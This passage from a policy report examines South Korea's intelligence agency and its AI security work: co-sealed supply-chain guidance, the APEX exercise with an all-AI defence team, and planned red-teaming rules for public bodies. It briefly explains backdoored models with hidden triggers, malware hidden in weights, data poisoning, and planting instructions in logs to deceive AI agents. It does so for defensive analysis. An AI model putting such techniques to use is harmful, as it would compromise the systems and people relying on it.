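The case against the NIS rests on its history and secrecy. Human Rights Watch (2020) criticised the broad, vague language of changes to the law governing the agency, even though the changes responded to concerns about past abuses. In autumn 2023 the NIS was also trying to amend the decree on its cybersecurity work. The consultation ran from 27 October to 6 December, so it was still open when the guidelines came out. According to Daum's *The government concerns about the NIS's enforcement ordinance to increase cybersecurity*, a report from the Kyunghyang newspaper, other parts of the government worried that offensive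 action against foreign hackers could cause diplomatic trouble, and they wanted fewer site visits and advance notice of security checks. Yoon Gun-young, a member of parliament, accused the agency of using cybersecurity as a pretext to expand its authority.

The NIS replied that the privacy regulator had accepted its draft. A year earlier, it had responded to similar criticism of its cybersecurity bill by saying that the information it wanted "pertains to cyberattacks, not individuals", according to The Asia Business Daily's *NIS Responds to 'Cybersecurity Law Concerns'*. The distinction is reasonable, but outsiders can't easily check whether an intelligence service keeps to it. The Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, has also noted criticism that the government's 2024 cybersecurity strategy has weak accountability and leaves out industry and civil society, although that criticism isn't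 specifically about the NIS.

Most of these objections are about the NIS's powers, and the co-seal gave it none. They matter more for putting the guidelines into practice, because providers are supposed to share what they learn from security incidents. A Korean AI company might tell KISA about an embarrassing weakness but hesitate to tell a spy agency. The decree on the NIS's cybersecurity work, as amended in March 2024, has an article on the "voluntary submission" of security information (National Intelligence Service, 2024), which depends on companies trusting the NIS.

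The NIS has since gained a larger role in the private sector. On 3 September 2026 the National Assembly passed an amendment that widened its cybersecurity duties, which had centred on cases with confirmed links to international or state-backed hackers. ETNews' *국정원법 개정, 사이버안보 역량 복원의 출발점* (2026), an opinion column, welcomed the change as a first step in restoring the country's cyber capabilities. According to MLex's *South Korean committee approves bill expanding NIS role in suspected cyberattacks* (2026), the version that a parliamentary committee approved in May let the agency inspect sites, request documents and interview people to find out whether international or state-backed hackers were behind an attack. It cited break-ins at the telecoms companies SK Telecom and KT. These investigative powers don't put the NIS in charge of how companies build AI.

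The division of work may change again. In November 2026, President Lee Jae Myung ordered a review of plans for a single cybersecurity body covering the public and private sectors. Experts told Bahk that the government would have to either create a new agency by law or strengthen the existing coordination, and that any new body would need real authority.

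## What the NIS has done in AI security cooperation since

Since November 2023, the NIS has co-sealed another joint document on AI security, run exercises with foreign agencies, hosted them at an annual summit in Seoul, and started writing AI security rules for Korean public bodies. These activities take very different amounts of effort, since an agency can co-seal a document after reading a draft, while an exercise takes months to prepare and mandatory rules change what every ministry has to do.

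### The supply chain guidance of March 2026

On 5 March 2026, the NIS added its seal to guidance on the AI supply chain, meaning the data, models, software, hardware and outside services that go into an AI system. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), part of the Australian Signals Directorate, had published the first version in October 2025. The NIS was one of seven agencies from outside Australia that joined the new version, along with the NSA, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, Japan's National Cybersecurity Office, and the Canadian, British and New Zealand cyber centres.

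The full count is therefore eight agencies from eight countries. The Asia Business Daily mentioned seven countries, which is correct if Korea is excluded. MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026) also has seven, but excludes Australia instead. All eight countries had backed the 2023 guidelines. The new list does not include CISA, the NIS's partner in the 2023 memorandum, or any agency from continental Europe.

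The drafting of this document is better documented than that of the 2023 guidelines. The text changed after Australia asked the NIS to take part. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's list of changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), describes a revision "in collaboration with co-sealing agencies" that included new sections on assessing the supply chain, revising risk management, quarantining outside data and testing models' performance. The list doesn't show which agency suggested what. Canada may have proposed the supply chain section, since it refers to a Canadian guide, but the main text has no similar reference to Korean work. Co-sealing agencies evidently had a chance to improve this document, which makes it a little more plausible that the NIS was able to comment on the 2023 draft.

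The new guidance is for organisations that buy AI as well as those that build it, and it encourages buyers to use its list of risks when questioning suppliers. This suits the NIS better than the 2023 guidelines did, because the public bodies the agency oversees buy much of their technology. The new guidance refers readers to the 2023 guidelines for wider advice on development.

| Area | Main risks | Main measures |
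|---|---|---|
| Data | Poor or biased data; poisoning; attackers extracting training data from a finished model | Quarantine and scan outside data; record where data came from; remove or disguise sensitive details |
| Machine learning models | Malicious code in model files; hidden backdoors; inputs designed to fool the model | Use file formats that can't run code; keep a register of approved versions; test models before and during use |
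| Software | Flawed or fake code libraries | Scan for malware; check that files are unaltered; keep a list of components |
| Infrastructure and hardware | Weaknesses in the drivers and firmware of AI chips | Require signed drivers and firmware; manage the hardware over a separate network |
| Third-party services | Suppliers' poor security; confusion over who is responsible | Assess and monitor suppliers; put security terms in contracts |

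The advice on models is the most specific to AI. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a hidden trigger. For example, a model that sorts letters for a ministry could handle every letter correctly except those containing a certain phrase, and a test without the phrase would miss the problem. Attackers can also hide malware in a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which antivirus software may not scan. Compressing the model or training it further can break up the hidden code, but often makes the model perform worse.

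Another measure is to train several models on different data and compare their answers, since a poisoned model's answers may differ from the others'. The Australian Cyber Security Centre acknowledges that this may be impractical for lower-risk systems and that hashes can't reveal tampering that occurred before publication.

The advice on contracts is probably the most useful part of the guidance for a Korean ministry. A buyer can limit a supplier's use of the buyer's data for training, reserve the right to audit the supplier, and require an "AI bill of materials", a list of what went into the system. But the guidance is voluntary, like the 2023 text, and each organisation decides which measures matter most.

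An NIS official said the recommendations were significant because they organised AI's particular risks systematically and focused on prevention, The Asia Business Daily reported. The official also promised continued support for the safe use of AI in Korea, "based on partnerships with major countries". In the reported comments, the official didn't say which measures Korean bodies should adopt first.

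### Joint documents without the NIS

The NIS is missing from two important AI security documents of 2026. In May, Australia's cyber centre led guidance on AI agents, which can plan and act without a person directing each step. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* lists CISA, the NSA and the Canadian, British and New Zealand cyber centres as the other participants. In June, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies warned leaders in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) that advanced AI would transform attack and defence within months.

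The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which have a long-standing intelligence partnership. The NIS's absence from both documents suggests that some of the closest cooperation on AI security happens in a smaller group, to which Korea doesn't belong. It doesn't suggest a quarrel with Korea, since Japan and Singapore are missing from both documents too.

The 2023 guidelines have little advice on agents, so the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) would have been a useful addition. It describes agents as beneficial for repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks. According to ExecutiveGov, a US news site on government contracting, it recommends introducing agents gradually, with human oversight and clear accountability. Korean agencies can follow this guidance without having signed it.

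Allied agencies have also published guidance on AI data security and on AI in operational technology, the computers that control machinery in places such as power stations. The Asia Business Daily mentioned neither in its account of the NIS's earlier work on AI supply chains. The omission is only weak evidence that the NIS didn't sign them, because the account gave examples rather than a full list.

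### Exercises and the "AI defence team"

In February 2025, the NIS co-hosted Defence Cyber Marvel 4, a British-led military cyber exercise, in Goyang, near Seoul. The British ambassador attended and the Korean defence company LIG Nex1 took part, according to *Cutting-edge cyber warfare encompassing AI, quantum computing, and satellite hacking* (Lee, 2025). The exercise fits the cyber partnership that Korea and Britain agreed on in November 2023, although the two countries might have held it without that agreement.

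The NIS also runs its own exercise, the Allied Power EXercise (APEX), which was held for the third time in September 2026. *국제 사이버 훈련 'APEX' 한국서 열려…자율형 AI 첫 적용* (김, 2026) reports that about 300 people from 57 agencies in 23 countries took part. The scenarios involved attacks on infrastructure such as power grids, 5G networks, subways and shipping. If a team failed to protect the subway, virtual trains collided. Participants also had to deal with news coverage and legal problems, and posted reports on threats they found so other teams could respond faster.

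The main novelty was a defence team made up entirely of AI agents, called Project Phalanx. The NIS's cyber centre led its development over four months, with the defence ministry, the National Security Research Institute, the security company Stealien and the Financial Security Institute. The agents worked together to detect threats, analyse attacks, plan responses, restore systems and write reports. An exercise official told 김 that people didn't intervene at all once the AI was running. A military participant said that defenders have to protect every part of a large network, and that automation could help them keep up.

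*국정원 추진 9대 사이버보안 정책...AI방어팀 세계 첫 구축* (방, 2026) reports that the NIS presented the team as a world first. Whether this is true depends on the definition, because automated security tools are much older than APEX. The new part may be giving an AI system a whole team's job in an international exercise.

The AI team's performance is also hard to judge. The organisers left it out of the scoring because it responded and wrote reports faster than people could. A foreign participant was also impressed by its speed. But 김's report has no figures for how many attacks the AI stopped or how often it raised false alarms. Speed alone is not enough, because an AI that quickly disconnects a healthy power station could do as much damage as an attacker.

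Project Phalanx used AI agents to defend other systems, while the 2023 guidelines cover the security of AI systems themselves. Both concerns apply if an agency gives such agents control of a real network, because an attacker might then try to deceive them, for example by planting instructions in the logs they read. The NIS could safely run the agents without human intervention in a simulated subway, but a real subway would need the restrictions and outside fail-safes that the guidelines recommend.

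### The Seoul summit and other exchanges

APEX takes place alongside Cyber Summit Korea, which the NIS and the National Security Research Institute have held since 2024. The programme includes a conference where countries exchange information, according to Money Today's *National Intelligence Service to Hold 'Cyber Summit Korea 2026' in September* (2026). The summit gives the NIS a regular reason to meet its foreign partners. Korea is the host, whereas it joined the 2023 guidelines late and other countries led them.

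Reports of the 2026 attendance differ slightly. On the opening day, *"사이버 위협 세계가 공동 대처"...국정원 주최 'CSK 2026' 개막* (방, 2026) reported delegations from 56 foreign agencies in 31 countries. Nine days later, the same reporter gave the total as 60 agencies from 33 countries. The higher figures may include late arrivals. They cover the summit's opening ceremony, so they don't conflict with the 23 countries at APEX.

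AI featured prominently on the agenda, with sessions on threats from highly capable AI and the security strategy Korea needs as organisations adopt the technology. Lee Jong-seok, the NIS's director, said in his opening speech that such AI had raised the level of threat. Other NIS sessions covered software supply chains and encryption that can withstand quantum computers. 방's opening-day report mentions no joint statement or new agreement on AI, so the summit's value probably lies more in contacts and shared experience.

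Some of the visitors came from countries that had backed the 2023 guidelines. Canada's military cyber command, federal police and signals intelligence agency worked together at APEX in 2025, according to Daniel's *CAFCYBERCOM joins Cyber Summit Korea and APEX 2025* (2025). The same week, the head of NÚKIB, the Czech cyber agency, which signed the guidelines, led a delegation to Seoul. Korea also handed the Czechs responsibility for the next NATO Cyber Champions Summit, according to NÚKIB's *Czech delegation in Korea takes over the baton* (2025). These contacts covered cybersecurity broadly, not only AI.

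### Rules for Korean public bodies

At home, the NIS set up a National AI Security Center in February 2025 to deal with threats such as leaks of sensitive information. That December it distributed an AI security guidebook. Searches did not turn up the text, so it is unclear whether the guidebook cites the 2023 guidelines or how closely it follows their 17 headings.

In the first half of 2026, the NIS examined how about 290 government and public bodies were using AI and managing its security, Bang reported in September. It was also red teaming AI systems at 17 bodies chosen from those that had asked for a security check. These bodies may be unusually careful or worried about security, so their results may not be typical of the public sector.

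The NIS planned to publish two documents in December 2026. The first is a red teaming guideline that explains how public bodies can test their own AI systems. The second, the "AI security playbook", covers mandatory security measures for AI in the public sector. Searches in early December found no report that either had appeared. The playbook could matter more to Korean officials than any document the NIS has co-sealed, because they would have to follow it.

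| Planned date | Measure |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Red teaming guideline and AI security playbook |
| 2027 | A test facility where public bodies and ethical hackers can attack AI systems safely |
| Second half of 2027 | A single NIS security check for cloud services sold to public bodies |
| 2028 | A system for securing and verifying AI supply chains |

The NIS also plans to work with Korea's AI Safety Institute on a database of threats involving cyberattacks, national security, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The two bodies would use it to develop safety tests for AI models. Such tests have mostly covered language models, but the NIS intends to extend them to agents. It also plans to use its threat-sharing system to post risk assessments and advice for public bodies that want to use open models. This could partly fill the gap that the 2023 guidelines left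 on open models.

The NIS is also preparing a guideline that affects AI less directly. It is meant to help public bodies sort data into classified, sensitive and open categories, so that they know which data they can use with AI and cloud services. The NIS has drawn on the system of the US standards agency NIST, according to *국정원, N2SF 데이터 분류 가이드라인 연내 마련…공공 AI·클라우드 활성화 기대* (박, 2026). A ministry with an AI assistant could use these categories to decide which files the assistant may open.

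The new cloud check would increase the NIS's influence over private companies. Companies now need both a certificate from the science ministry's scheme and verification by the NIS to sell cloud services to the public sector. From the second half of 2027, they would need only the NIS's approval. Because many AI products run in the cloud, the agency could influence their security before a ministry buys them. The NIS plans to set up a review committee of outside experts to make the process more transparent, and to allow flexible exemptions for some services, such as generative AI that handles only public information.

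In June 2026, the NIS published a plan for software supply chain security with the science ministry and KISA. The NIS and the ministry are also running a trial in which eight public bodies and seven companies let well-intentioned researchers look for security flaws and report them. In July, the ministry and KISA published their own manual on AI security threats and a guide to AI red teaming, according to ZDNet Korea's *"AI 보안위협 이렇게 대응하세요"* (2026). A company that sells AI to both ministries and private customers may therefore have two official guides to red teaming, which would be inconvenient if they recommended different tests.

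### Did the guidelines influence Korean practice?

Several Korean measures resemble the 2023 guidelines.

| Heading in the guidelines | Similar Korean measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Raise staff awareness of threats and risks | NIS session on safe AI use for about 800 officials | Held in 2025 |
| Secure your supply chain | Verification system for AI supply chains | Planned for 2028 |
| Release AI responsibly | Red teaming of public bodies' AI systems | Under way in September 2026 |
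| Collect and share lessons learned | Sharing risk assessments of open models | Planned |

But these similarities are weak evidence of influence. Training staff, checking suppliers and testing systems are standard security practice, and the NIS could have adopted them for AI without reading the guidelines. The agency began writing chatbot rules seven months before it co-sealed the guidelines. It also uses other foreign frameworks, such as NIST's for its data categories.

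The best evidence of a connection is from March 2026, when the Asia Business Daily, probably relying on the NIS's announcement, presented the 2023 guidelines and the December 2025 guidebook as parts of the agency's continuing work on AI supply chain attacks. This suggests that the NIS still valued the guidelines more than two years later, but it doesn't show that the guidebook drew on them.

The playbook should provide a better test. A citation of the guidelines would be the clearest evidence, but distinctive details would also count, such as a requirement to share a model's hashes as soon as training ends. A general instruction to test AI systems and train staff would be very weak evidence.
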